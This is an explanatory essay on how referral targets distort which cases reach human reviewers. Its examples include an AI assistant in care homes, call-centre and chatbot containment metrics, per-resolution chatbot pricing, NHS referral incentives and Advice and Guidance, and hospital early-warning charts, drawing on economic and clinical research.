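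Even when a reviewer does reach a verdict on a value question, that verdict may count against the referral. Operators often measure yield as the share of reviews in which the reviewer corrects the system, and Facebook's action rate for content moderation is a similar measure. If the assistant has picked the wrong one of two conflicting rotas, the correction is clear. But a nurse may think for an hour about the widow, decide that the assistant's suggestion was one of several defensible ones, and record no correction, so the referral looks like a waste of time.

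Suppose the assistant refers 100 cases a week, 50 involving conflicting records and 50 involving value questions. Reviewers correct 60% of the conflicting-records cases and 20% of the value questions. Each week the operator retrains the assistant so that each kind's share of referrals matches its share of the previous week's corrections.

| Week | Conflicting records referred | Value questions referred | Corrections | Yield |
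|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 + 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 45 + 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 54 + 2 | 56% |
| 4 | about 96 | about 4 | about 58 + 1 | 59% |

Value questions fall from half of all referrals to about 4% in three rounds of retraining, even though as many arrive in week 4 as in week 1. The yield improves every week. With only four value questions under review, there is about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that reviewers correct none of them. If that happens, the system would refer no value questions after the next round of retraining, and it would receive no verdicts that could lead it to refer them again.

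Real retraining is less mechanical than this, and the outcome depends on what the operator records as a success. The drift in the table comes from treating a changed answer as the sign that a case needed a reviewer. If reviewers instead marked whether each case had needed a person, most of the 50 value questions might have counted in favour of referring more.

Lykouris and Weng suggest also valuing a review for how much its verdict improves later decisions about similar posts, which a rule based only on the current post leaves out. Their algorithm keeps one place in the queue for a post whose verdict would be especially informative, and reviewers take that post first. Reviewing a sample of unreferred cases serves a similar purpose. A desk with a target of 200 doesn't have time for either method.

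Attempts to correct this drift can also go too far. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that deliberately collecting examples of a rare class helps to find them, but that doing so repeatedly may narrow the range of contexts in the collection. A network that always referred questions about dead husbands would soon have plenty of verdicts on that subject, but perhaps few on others, such as residents who refuse to wash.

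*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between bail judges to compare their decisions with a program's. Because some judges are more lenient, the records contain outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. A care-home network that applies one threshold everywhere has no such variation to learn from.

### When one task is measured and the other is not

Economists have a general result that applies to the pressure a count target puts on reviewers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many contracts pay a fixed wage even where the employer could measure output. One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how carefully he handles the details. The contractor divides his effort between speed and detail, and will do a reasonable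 amount of work without a bonus.

With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide his effort as the owner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time pays him more for an hour spent on speed than for an hour spent on detail, so he moves all his effort to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to the owner without any attention to detail, so the best contract contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

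They also give a more general formula for two tasks of which only one can be measured. The best rate of pay for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the worker's personal cost of effort changes, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort he takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one. When effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and paying for the measured task increases effort on both.

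At the review desk, every minute spent on an easy case is taken from the hard ones, so the ratio is 1. If a hard case is worth 10, the expression is 0.33 − 0.17, which is positive, so rewarding the number of reviews makes sense. If a hard case is worth 40, the expression is 0.33 − 0.67, which is negative, so any reward for the number of reviews shifts effort in the wrong direction. Whether a count target does harm therefore depends on the value of a hard case, which the manager struggled to estimate.

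The result applies only partly to referral. A desk that answers only rota questions is still useful, so the assumption behind the strict "no bonus" result is too strong here. The theory is also about people who respond to pay. Software has no effort to save, but an operator who tunes a referral score to raise a measured figure can shift cases in much the same way. A fixed wage also does not guarantee good work on hard cases. It works in the model because the contractor is willing to follow the owner's wishes when he has no incentive to do otherwise.

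Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another response, which is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. The network could set up a desk with a daily target for conflicting records, and a separate desk with no target for value questions. This protects the second desk's time, though somebody still has to decide how many nurses to assign to it and which cases to send there.

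### What each kind of target favours

Operators also set targets for yield, cost and speed, and each encourages a different selection of cases. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how companies can deploy AI agents reliably, warns that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it does not measure what happens to the deferred cases. Figures for yield, cost and speed have similar gaps. The table applies the reasoning above to five common targets, assuming that reviewers' time is limited and nobody checks the cases that were not referred.

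| Target | Over-referred | Under-referred | Figure that looks good meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the referral rate | Near-identical questions that all score high on a busy day | Unsettled questions with middling scores, when many others arrive | A steady referral rate, often with a rising yield |
| Floor on the referral rate | Settled questions that a reviewer can close in minutes | Questions that take an hour or more | The number of cases that a person has reviewed |
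| Yield, measured as corrections | Factual mistakes, such as a wrong rota | Contested questions on which reviewers often leave the answer as it was | Corrections per 100 referrals |
| Cost per case | Short cases that one junior reviewer can settle | Cases that need a manager, the family or a meeting | The average cost of a review |
| Speed | Questions with an answer already on file | Questions on which reviewers must consult or disagree | The average time to an answer |

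## What happened when call centres were measured on escalations?

Call centres have long worked to targets of this kind. Typically, a first-tier agent takes the call and either solves the problem or passes it to a second-tier expert, who knows more and costs more. Researchers call the first-tier agent a gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper may now be a chatbot. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, describe BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs customer service for universities and colleges. Its agents and chatbots handle most requests and send the rest to the client's staff.

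### What managers count

"Escalation rate" is another name for the referral rate. First-contact resolution is the share of problems settled in a single contact, and handling time is the average number of minutes a contact takes. When call centres automated, they also began measuring the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent.

The three older measures partly check each other. An agent can cut her handling time by transferring every awkward call, but that raises her escalation rate. If she keeps calls she can't solve, her escalation rate falls, but her calls get longer and customers ring back. Containment has no built-in check like this. A chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so nobody notices when it keeps a customer for an hour.

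Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 contacts in a day.

| What happened | Contacts | Contained? | Problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solved the problem | 450 | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot gave a wrong answer and the customer believed it | 150 | Yes | No |
| The customer gave up | 100 | Yes | No |
| The customer reached a human agent | 300 | No | Usually |

The containment rate is 70%, although the chatbot solved only 45% of the problems. If the bank moved the option to speak to a person to the end of a longer menu, 60 of the 300 customers who would have reached an agent might give up on the way. Containment would then rise to 76%, even though the chatbot had solved no more problems.

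A containment target of 76% caps referrals at 24%. The bank met the target by making it more tedious to reach a person and letting customers drop out. It did not change any threshold, so an operator who audits only the threshold would miss this.

The 150 wrong answers are harder to find than the 100 people who gave up. Some customers who got a wrong answer will come back when a payment fails, and the bank can then trace the mistake. A poor suggestion about the widow's husband causes no failed payment, so the bank would go on counting that contact as contained.

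### The gatekeeper's choice

*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) is the standard economic treatment of the first tier. In its model, a gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. Shumsky and Pinker derive the best referral rate for the firm from the costs of treatment by each tier.

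In an invented example, an attempt by the first-tier agent costs the firm $2 and an expert costs $10. If the attempt fails, the firm also pays for the expert and loses $6 in goodwill. If the chance of success is f, attempting the problem costs an average of 2 + 16(1 − f) dollars and referring it costs $10, so the agent should attempt it whenever f is above one half. If complexity x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agent's chance of success is 1 − x, she should refer half her calls.

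The best referral rate depends on the mix of calls, as it did under the cost rule for the care homes. If complexity is instead spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, perhaps because customers now solve the simplest problems online, the agent should refer 62.5% of calls. If the firm still holds her to 50%, she will have to attempt problems that she has only a 40% chance of solving.

Shumsky and Pinker study a firm that can't tell its agent which calls to refer, because only she knows how complex each problem is and how good she is at solving it. The firm has to influence her through pay. If it pays her only for the number of customers she deals with, she does best to refer any problem that takes longer to solve than to transfer, but if it only penalises referrals, she does best to attempt every problem.

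Paying an agent a bonus for reaching the right referral rate is sometimes enough, but Shumsky and Pinker conclude that the firm may also need a bonus for customer volume to get the best possible result. A bonus on the rate alone gives the agent no reason to move on to the next caller. The firm also can't tell from the rate which calls she referred, so she could reach a 50% target by keeping the pleasant customers and referring the rest.

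Agents also differ in ability. Suppose an experienced agent's chance of success is 1 − 0.625x and a newcomer's is 1 − 1.25x, or zero where that figure would be negative. With the same costs, the first should refer 20% of calls and the second 60%. A common target of 40% makes the experienced agent refer problems she had a 50–62.5% chance of solving, and makes the newcomer attempt some where his chance is as low as 25%.

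Shumsky and Pinker find that a firm can still get the best result from two types of gatekeeper. It can offer two contracts, designed so that each type picks the one meant for it, or a single contract that leads both types to make the right decisions. A referral-rate bonus can therefore work if the firm knows the right rate, rather than picking one to fit its budget, and also pays for volume where necessary.

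### A bank that put transfers on its scorecard

Managers have decent reasons to want fewer transfers. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers strongly disliked "cold" transfers, in which the first agent passes them to a colleague who knows nothing about the problem. They preferred "warm" transfers, in which the first agent introduces them and passes on the relevant details, even if that meant a longer wait.

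*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes how an American bank responded to transfers at a call centre serving about three million consumers and small-business owners. In late 2017, its managers found that some agents transferred 3.8% of customers who called about access to online banking, while others transferred 36.9%. They took the spread as a sign that agents could change their habits with the right incentives, though differences in ability might also explain some of it.

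In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. It combined measures of customer satisfaction with a productivity score that encouraged agents to transfer long problems quickly and discouraged them from transferring short ones, without capping transfers. The median agent's transfer rate on these calls was 8.9% over the next six months, down from 13.6% in the six months before. Over the next twelve months it was 9.8%, down from 13.9% in the twelve months before. Rates fell substantially for most agents, but not for the roughly 15% who transferred most.

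This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and some of the agents changed between the two periods. The figures leave little doubt that transfers fell, but they don't show whether the extra customers who stayed with the first agent got their problems solved.

To study how people respond to a penalty for transferring requests, Hathaway and colleagues built a small game and recruited players online. Players had a 50% chance of solving each request at the first attempt, which took 10 units of time. If that failed, they could make a second attempt, which took longer but always worked, or transfer the request and start on the next one. A solved request earned 100 points. Some players lost 10 points for each transfer, and others lost nothing.

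Two versions of the experiment gave players equally large incentives to transfer, but in different forms. One had no charge and a second attempt that took 25 units of time, while the other had the 10-point charge and a second attempt that took 30. In both, a player who always transferred earned 12.5% more per unit of time than one who never did, so a player who cared only about points should have behaved the same way. On average, players transferred 65% of the requests they could have transferred in the version without the charge and 55% in the version with it.

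Hathaway and colleagues estimate from 273 players that, when transferring and continuing paid equally well, the charge lowered transfers by about 14 percentage points more than the payoffs justified. The gap almost disappeared when transferring was better by about 24–25%, with transfer rates of 68% without the charge and 66% with it. Players who did worse on the comprehension questions reacted more strongly to the charge. Hathaway and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a mental shortcut: people who find the sums difficult treat a penalty as a signal to avoid transfers.

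They suggest, without claiming it definitely, that transfers at the bank may therefore have fallen too far. The players earned about $4 each for 15 minutes' work, and an experienced agent with a real bonus at stake may well calculate better. Software would not have this bias. But an operator who penalises referrals to people should expect staff to cut back on them by more than the penalty warrants, especially in borderline cases.

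### Customers who want a person and can't get one

In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American consumer finance regulator, expected banks to have strong financial incentives to replace support in person, by phone and by live chat. It warned that deficient chatbots that block access to a person can lead to breaches of the law and other harms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023) quotes the CFPB's term for the worst case, a "doom loop" of "repetitive, unhelpful jargon or legalese without an offramp" to a human representative. Customers who can reach a representative may still face unreasonable waits.

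According to CFPB figures in the National Law Review, 37% of the US population, or 98 million people, used a financial institution's chatbot in 2022. This count doesn't show how many of them got stuck. The CFPB's account is good evidence that the failure in the bank example happens, but weaker evidence that targets cause it, because a badly built chatbot can trap people even without a containment target.

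*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) offers firmer evidence from a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI agent handled chats, and human workers could take over. The researchers compared these chats with chats that people handled throughout, using customers' ratings and the retrial rate, which reflects how often customers had to try again.

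When the AI agent finished a chat alone, the retrial rate did not differ significantly from that of chats handled by people. Ratings were lower, which the researchers attributed to how the agent communicated. In this operation, most of the chats the agent contained were probably resolved about as well as they would have been by a person.

Late handovers had worse results than early ones. When a worker took over because an algorithm had detected frustration or scepticism, the retrial rate was 6 percentage points higher than for human-handled chats, and ratings were 0.93 points lower. When workers stepped in by choice before the algorithm reacted, the retrial rate was 3.2 percentage points lower, though this result was only weakly significant, and ratings were 0.52 points lower. Customers who become frustrated may have had harder problems from the start, so timing may not explain the whole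 difference. If timing explains much of it, an operator who raises the frustration threshold to save on staff will bring workers in when they can help least.

Automation can also improve access to people. In numerical examples, Dada and colleagues find that adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce the best number of live agents, and may make it worthwhile for them to spend longer on each customer. But access improves only if the firm keeps its staff once the chatbot handles the easy work, and the CFPB was concerned that banks would cut staff.

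### Paying by the resolved conversation

A chatbot vendor's pricing can create a containment target even if nobody sets one. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its AI agent, Fin. Intercom counts a resolution when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution". Asking for a person counts as asking for more help, as does a follow-up question that shows the problem remains. Fin must have given an actual answer, and the client pays at most once per conversation.

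Of the 1,000 contacts above, this definition covers the 450 solved problems and the 150 wrong answers that customers believed. If 60 of the 100 people who gave up had first received some answer, the vendor would bill $653.40 for 660 resolutions, including $207.90 for unsolved problems.

Each time a customer asks for a person, the vendor loses its 99-cent fee. The client also has a short-term interest in avoiding these requests. If a human agent costs it $5 per contact, it saves about $4 whenever a customer leaves without asking for one, until enough of those customers take their business elsewhere. Only the customer has an immediate reason to object, and the customer has no say in the contract.

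Intercom defends charging per resolution by arguing that the alternatives are worse. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a promotional account by Stripe, which processes Intercom's payments, argues that this pricing ties Intercom's success to its clients' results. Software companies traditionally charge for each employee who uses a product. Stripe points out that a client with 1,000 customer-service staff might eventually need only 200, so the vendor's income would shrink as its product improved. Charging for every conversation would not reflect the value delivered either.

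This argument has some merit. A vendor paid per conversation earns as much from a useless reply as from a good one, whereas under Intercom's terms it loses the fee if the customer explicitly complains. But the argument is strongest for confirmed resolutions. According to Stripe's account, clients pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, though Intercom's definition of a resolution is wider.

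In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a business user complains that the software marks conversations as resolved by Fin even when a human agent replied afterwards. Another user guesses that this is because, if a staff reply cancelled the charge, clients could avoid paying by answering customers directly without formally routing the conversation to their team. Intercom and its clients therefore both have a motive to skew the count, and when a customer leaves without saying whether the problem was solved, that is poor evidence for either side.

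Other arrangements weaken the link between income and containment. BlackBeltHelp's clients pay for engineers to train the chatbot, so one more contained conversation earns the company nothing. In the telephone version of Fin, Intercom charges for a handover if it completes a procedure the client has set up, but not if the caller simply asks for a person. A care-home network could likewise pay its vendor for correctly sending the widow's question to a nurse. Under the ordinary definition of a resolution, a care worker who typed "Ok thanks" after the assistant's suggestion would have confirmed one.

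Contract terms can't show whether payment per resolution has made any chatbot slower to hand customers over. There is little independent evidence, and most writing about containment comes from companies that sell chatbots. Outsourcing theory does give clients a reason to keep the second tier in-house. Lee, Pinker and Shumsky (2012), in *Outsourcing a Two-Level Service Process*, find that when a client hands both tiers to a vendor, a contract that is best for the client may not exist.

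### When referring costs the first tier nothing

Removing every penalty for referral creates the opposite problem, as the versions of the game without a penalty for transfers show. When a second attempt took 25 units of time, a player who always transferred could start 20 requests in 200 units, solving ten and passing on ten, for 1,000 points, while a player who never transferred would take on about nine and solve them all, for 889 points. Most players sensibly transferred, even though they knew that a second attempt was certain to succeed.

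The game did not count the cost of the experts' time. If an expert also needs 25 units for each transferred request and costs twice as much per unit, always transferring costs the firm the equivalent of 35 units per request, compared with 22.5 if the first tier keeps everything. The firm would be paying experts to do work that its front line could do, while the front line would look very productive on the scorecard.

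Some players transferred requests against their own interest. Continuing paid better when the second attempt took only 15 units, but they still transferred 36% of the requests they could have finished. Hathaway and colleagues found mistakes of similar size in both directions when transfers were free, so these transfers look more like ordinary error than laziness.

Agents are also more tempted to transfer when customers are waiting, just as the midwives in *Gatekeepers at Work* refer more when they are busy. In a second experiment with free transfers and a second attempt of 30 units, players transferred 65% of requests when another customer was waiting and 40% when nobody was. The difference matched what the payoffs justified, so this time players showed no systematic bias. Hathaway and colleagues therefore suggest influencing transfers by showing agents the queue, which is gentler than fining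 them. But their model leaves out the experts' own queue, and agents who clear a rush by transferring more may only move it to the experts.

When software decides what to refer, the agent no longer has a personal stake in the decision. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, treats this as a trade-off. A human gatekeeper can pick up cues that never enter the data, but because nobody can verify them, she can also use them as an excuse to refer whatever suits her. An algorithm can neither pick up these cues nor use them as an excuse. Its threshold still depends on who bears the cost of a referral. If the homes in the care network paid nothing for the nurses' time, a home manager who could adjust the assistant would have little reason not to set its threshold very low, and the nurses would spend their shifts on rotas that the homes could have checked themselves.

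## What happened when hospitals and family doctors worked to referral targets?

Family doctors in England do much the same job as the first tier of a call centre. Patients usually need a referral from a general practitioner (GP) to see a hospital specialist about a problem that isn't an emergency, and the GP treats what she can and refers the rest. The National Health Service (NHS) pays for both GP and hospital care and has long hospital waiting lists, so the bodies that run it have often tried to reduce referrals. Hospitals also have gatekeepers, such as ward nurses and midwives, and in a few cases researchers have been able to check what happened to the patients.

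### Paying practices to refer less

In 2015 the doctors' magazine Pulse found that at least nine clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then planned and bought health care, were offering GP practices money for meeting targets on hospital use. England had more than 200 such groups, and it was unclear how many others did the same. BBC News' *GPs being paid to cut patient referrals* describes several schemes. Birmingham South Central offered practices more than £11,000 to cut outpatient attendances, emergency visits and emergency admissions by 1%, and left cancer referrals out of the count. Lambeth paid practices for moving towards the average referral rate. North East Lincolnshire offered the equivalent of more than £6,000 to practices that cut their outpatient referrals to the level of the 25% of practices that referred least. Its count included urgent referrals for suspected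 cancer, which should get a patient to a specialist within two weeks.

Counting cancer referrals towards a target can reduce other referrals, even if no doctor would hold back a cancer referral. Suppose a practice makes 1,000 referrals a year, 100 of them for suspected cancer, and earns a bonus for cutting the total to 800. If the cancer referrals stay at 100, it has to cut the others from 900 to 700, or by 22%. But the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, wanted GPs to nearly double the number of patients they sent for cancer tests. A practice that followed this advice and made 190 cancer referrals would have room for only 610 others, a cut of 32%. A patient with a bad hip would then be less likely to see a surgeon because the practice was referring more patients for suspected cancer.

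Peter Melton, a GP and the chief clinical officer of the North East Lincolnshire group, told the BBC that the scheme was meant to improve standards of care, not to reduce referrals as such. He expected practices to investigate more locally and monitor patients first, instead of referring them automatically. He also said his area was already among the best in England at getting patients with suspected cancer to a consultant within two weeks.

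In *Should GPs be paid to reduce unnecessary referrals?* (Shaw and Melton, 2015), a debate in the BMJ, Melton argues for such payments and the ethicist David Shaw argues against them. Shaw cites the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors and forbids them to accept any inducement that may affect, or seem to affect, how they refer patients. He asks whether doctors really tell patients that they are being paid for not referring them.

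Melton's defence is a reasonable account of good practice. If a GP can investigate a sore knee properly herself, fewer patients need a specialist and her referral rate falls. But the practice is paid for its rate, which it can also lower by waiting longer to refer patients. The commissioning group can't tell from the rate which has happened. Nor does the payment show that any practice withheld a referral that a patient needed.

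A commentary from the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, argues that nobody should aim for a particular referral rate. Rates can differ tenfold between practices, partly because their patients differ and partly because GPs differ in confidence and skill. More skill doesn't always mean fewer referrals, and when the NHS introduced GPs with a special interest in one branch of medicine, referrals sometimes rose because these doctors were better at spotting patients who needed a specialist. The commentary adds that many patients with cancer or kidney disease already reach a specialist late, so under-referral is as much of a problem as over-referral. It recommends using a practice's rate only as a prompt for reviewing its referrals.

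An AI system could show the same pattern. In the care-home network example, unsettled questions had an average score of 2 and settled ones an average of 0. If the developers improved the score so that unsettled questions averaged 3, and the threshold stayed at 1.5, referrals would rise from 980 to about 1,100 and missed questions would fall from 154 to about 33. A manager who watched only the referral rate would see a 12% rise and might conclude that the update had made the assistant worse. Holding referrals at 980 would do little harm, since misses would rise only to about 40. Paying the developers for a lower rate would do more harm, because it would give them a reason not to make the improvement.

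### Asking a specialist instead of referring

The NHS has since turned to Advice and Guidance. A GP writes to a hospital specialist about a named patient, usually through the national electronic referral system, before or instead of making a referral. The specialist can reply with advice that lets the GP carry on treating the patient, or can turn the request into a referral if the GP has agreed. NHS England, which runs the service, counts a request as "diverted" when the specialist returns it with advice that officials expect to have replaced a referral.

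Hospitals and GP practices have both had financial reasons to use advice and guidance. The 2022 recovery plan let hospitals count diverted requests towards an activity target that qualified them for extra payments (Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie, 2026, *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care*). From April 2025, practices received £20 per request, whatever the specialist replied. The government hoped that GPs would make 4 million requests in 2025/26 and that 2 million of them would be diverted. Pulse's *GP A&G requests set to fall short of budget allocated for scheme* reports about 2.6 million requests and 1.1 million diversions by the end of December. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that it had funded "up to" 4 million requests and had not set a target.

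The payment seems to have changed GPs' behaviour only a little. Diverted requests rose by 18% between April and November 2025 compared with a year earlier, but they had already risen by 13% the year before. Rolewicz and colleagues found no indication that the policy had sped up this growth, although the payments had cost an estimated £43.5 million by then. Ordinary referrals still rose by 3%. In February 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the £20 payment and move the money into practices' core funding. The new GP contract instead requires practices to use Advice and Guidance before or in place of a planned referral "where clinically appropriate".

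The following month, a government framework set out an aim "to contribute to a diversion rate of at least 25%" by March 2027 in at least ten high-volume specialties, according to Pulse's *Government sets target for one in four GP referrals to be ‘diverted’*. The press and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, objected. By 31 March, the Health Secretary, Wes Streeting, had denied that GPs had a one-in-four target, in a letter reprinted in the Department of Health and Social Care's *How Advice and Guidance is helping to cut waiting times for patients* (2026).

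In April, Amanda Doyle, NHS England's director of primary care, wrote to GPs that there was "no national target" for diverting a fixed proportion of referrals. According to Pulse's *NHS England backtracks on target for one in four GP referrals*, she called the 25% an estimate of how many patients a consultant could appropriately support without an outpatient appointment. She wrote that the clinical threshold for referral had not changed.

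The main difference between an estimate and a target is whether a hospital that diverts only 15% of patients faces consequences. The framework's figure came with a deadline and a link to national waiting-time goals, so a hospital manager could easily have taken it as a target. After Doyle's letter, a manager who tells specialists to divert a quarter of patients can't claim that the national body requires it.

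Her assurance about the threshold is harder to assess, because a patient now has to pass two thresholds. The GP decides whether to ask for a specialist, and the specialist decides whether to see the patient. NHS England plans to send all requests and planned referrals, except urgent ones for suspected cancer, through a single point of access, where a specialist team chooses the next step. The specialist's threshold could then rise while the GP's stayed the same, and specialists would see fewer patients. Doyle's letter partly deals with this by saying that a GP who is still concerned after receiving advice should have a clear route to a referral.

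### What the safety investigators found

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients in England, looked into the scheme between April and July 2026. Its interim report, *Electronic patient record systems*, draws on evidence from people at more than 100 GP practices and from hospitals across most of the country. Clinicians said most exchanges of advice had helped their patients. In several areas, they described quicker specialist input and shorter waits. One GP received detailed replies that helped bring a patient's symptoms under control quickly. The scheme had most support where GPs and specialists had designed it together and had enough staff for it.

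HSSIB also found that the scheme had contributed to physical and psychological harm, and it describes three cases. In one, a GP asked a neurologist for advice about a man with epilepsy who was having repeated seizures. After a month without a reply, she sent an urgent referral, which went unanswered for more than six weeks. The man died after a seizure at home. The coroner pointed to several factors in his care, including the delayed responses.

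In the second case, a GP asked for advice about a patient with blood in the urine. The hospital turned the request into a referral, then cancelled it by accident and told neither the GP nor the patient. Six months later, doctors found endometrial cancer that required major surgery. In the third case, a GP repeatedly referred a patient with a suspected skin cancer through a pathway that reportedly made Advice and Guidance compulsory. Each time, a specialist looked at a photograph and replied with advice. More than six months later, the patient saw a specialist, who diagnosed a melanoma that was more advanced than when the GP first suspected it.

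Under national guidance, Advice and Guidance should not replace an urgent referral for suspected cancer. But HSSIB found local pathways in which GPs used it when they suspected cancer, for example in dermatology, and reported incidents in which this had delayed the diagnosis. Some replies about suspected skin cancers took more than six months.

HSSIB could not determine how common such harm is. Its investigators searched about 494,000 patient-safety records from 2023 to 2025 and found 63 that mentioned the scheme. In 25 of these, the scheme may have contributed to actual or potential physical harm. One recorded severe harm, and 15 recorded none. GPs sent more than 8.5 million requests in the same three years, so the recorded rate is tiny. But HSSIB doesn't find this reassuring, because practices often fail to report incidents to the national database, the database has no category for Advice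 and Guidance, and clinicians described many more cases than it contained.

HSSIB attributes the harm to how local organisations implemented the scheme, fitted it into other processes and monitored it. Replies were late or vague, patients got lost between computer systems, and some areas made GPs ask for advice before they could refer. Specialists also often lacked time to reply. A good request takes about ten minutes to answer, so the 342,005 that GPs sent in March 2026 would take about 57,000 hours. In a survey by the Royal College of Physicians, about half of the doctors who gave such advice had no time set aside for it.

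HSSIB says much less about targets, and doesn't attribute any case of harm to one. GPs and hospital staff told investigators that some local schemes came with "rejection targets", which raised concerns about accountability and workload. Several organisations also feared that targets for turning referrals into advice would make patients less safe. National officials replied that they had never intended to set performance targets and that hospitals had misinterpreted them, though they accepted that their own wording had contributed to the misunderstanding.

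The first two failures, an unanswered letter and a cancelled appointment, can happen whether or not anyone counts diversions. The melanoma case is closer to a distorted threshold, because a specialist under pressure to divert more patients would have a reason to send that advice. But a photograph can also mislead a specialist who has no target. HSSIB's findings are therefore good evidence that patients can suffer when a service makes it harder to refer them, but weak evidence that numerical targets were responsible.

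In 2025/26, as a safeguard, regional health boards were supposed to do an audit wherever the diversion rate exceeded the national average of 45%. But the national dashboard couldn't show which referrals had been diverted, so the boards had to count them by hand. HSSIB saw no such audits while gathering evidence, although NHS England later supplied an example.

The comparison with an AI system is limited because someone with medical training reads every request for advice, and a GP who disagrees with the reply can try again. When the care-home assistant answers a question alone, no one with medical training reads it, and the care worker may not know that there was anything to dispute.

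### Two ways to reach 25%

Suppose GPs send a hospital department 1,000 requests and referrals, and its specialists return 200 with advice, a diversion rate of 20%. The specialists could reach 25% by returning another 50, which would keep those patients out of the clinic. Some of them would be better off with quick advice, but others might be like the patient with the melanoma.

The GPs could also raise the rate by asking about 67 extra problems so trivial that a specialist would certainly send them back. The department would then have returned 267 of 1,067 requests, or 25%. The same 800 patients would still be waiting to be seen, and the specialists would have spent about 11 more hours writing replies. In a comment under Pulse's report on the 25% aim, one GP joked that he would refer every slightly low vitamin D result to rheumatology so that his colleagues could divert it and meet their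 target.

A joke isn't evidence that anyone does this, but something similar can happen without any intention to cheat. Rolewicz and colleagues think it likely that some diverted requests would never have become referrals. As the scheme spreads, GPs ask or record more questions they would once have settled alone or by informal email. The £20 payment may have encouraged this, since it was the same for trivial and serious questions. But if GPs had sent many more trivial requests, the share that specialists diverted should have risen. It fell slightly, from an average of 51% in the three previous years to 49% between April and November 2025, which suggests that padding was not widespread.

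The rate also depends on what officials divide by. HSSIB reports that in March 2026 hospitals had processed 67% of the requests for advice and diverted 30%. If both figures are shares of all requests, hospitals diverted 45% of those they had processed. The 25% in the government's framework covered ordinary referrals too, so it can't be compared with the 30% or the 45%. An operator of an AI system can likewise change the referral rate it reports, without handling any question differently, by including or leaving out greetings, duplicates and requests that users abandoned.

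### Emergency calls on hospital wards

On hospital wards, the referral threshold is often printed on the patient's chart. Nurses record pulse, blood pressure, breathing and other signs, and should call for help when a reading falls outside set limits. The standard is fixed in principle, but staff can change the limits for a particular patient or not call.

*Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015) reports on the charts of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Each chart had three coloured zones. A reading in the mildest zone triggered a call to a senior ward nurse, one in the next zone a call to the team in charge of the patient, and one in the most serious zone a call to a medical emergency team. Staff could also record a modification, a note that a certain reading did not require the usual response for that patient. The charts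 contained 3,440 triggers, or nearly 17 per patient.

| Who should respond | Triggers | Modified | Calls made | Unmodified triggers with no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior ward nurse | 2,330 | 26.8% | 383 | 77.5% |
| Patient's own team | 825 | 38.1% | 180 | 64.8% |
| Medical emergency team | 285 | 42.1% | 99 | 40.0% |
| All | 3,440 | 30.8% | 662 | 72.2% |

Staff modified 1,058 of the triggers. Of the 2,382 that remained in force, 1,720 led to no call. Fewer than one in five of all the triggers led to a call, so the written threshold describes only a small part of what happened.

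Staff may have been protecting themselves from work, but Flabouris and colleagues did not measure motives, and they offer several other explanations. Many of the patients were old, and about a third had an order not to resuscitate them at some point in their stay. Such patients often have abnormal readings, and an emergency visit may do little for them. The milder readings are also poor predictors of serious trouble. The hospital had introduced the chart only three months before the first observations, so some staff may not have known it well. They also suggest "alarm fatigue", in which people stop responding to a warning because it sounds so often.

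In the study, modifications and missed calls both correlated closely with the number of triggers (0.91 and 0.99 respectively). This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but much of the correlation would be expected anyway, because a patient with thirty triggers has more opportunities for a missed call than a patient with three. The study does not show how much harm the missed calls did. Of the 29 patients who died, 28 had a do-not-resuscitate order by the time of death.

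Modifications are easier to check later than missed calls. A modification can be good medicine. If a patient with chronic lung disease has low oxygen every day, a note on the chart prevents pointless calls, much as an agreed line in a care plan would answer the question about the widow's husband. A colleague can also read the note and challenge it. A missed call leaves only a reading in a coloured zone, and nobody can tell from it whether the nurse made a judgement, forgot, or was busy with someone else.

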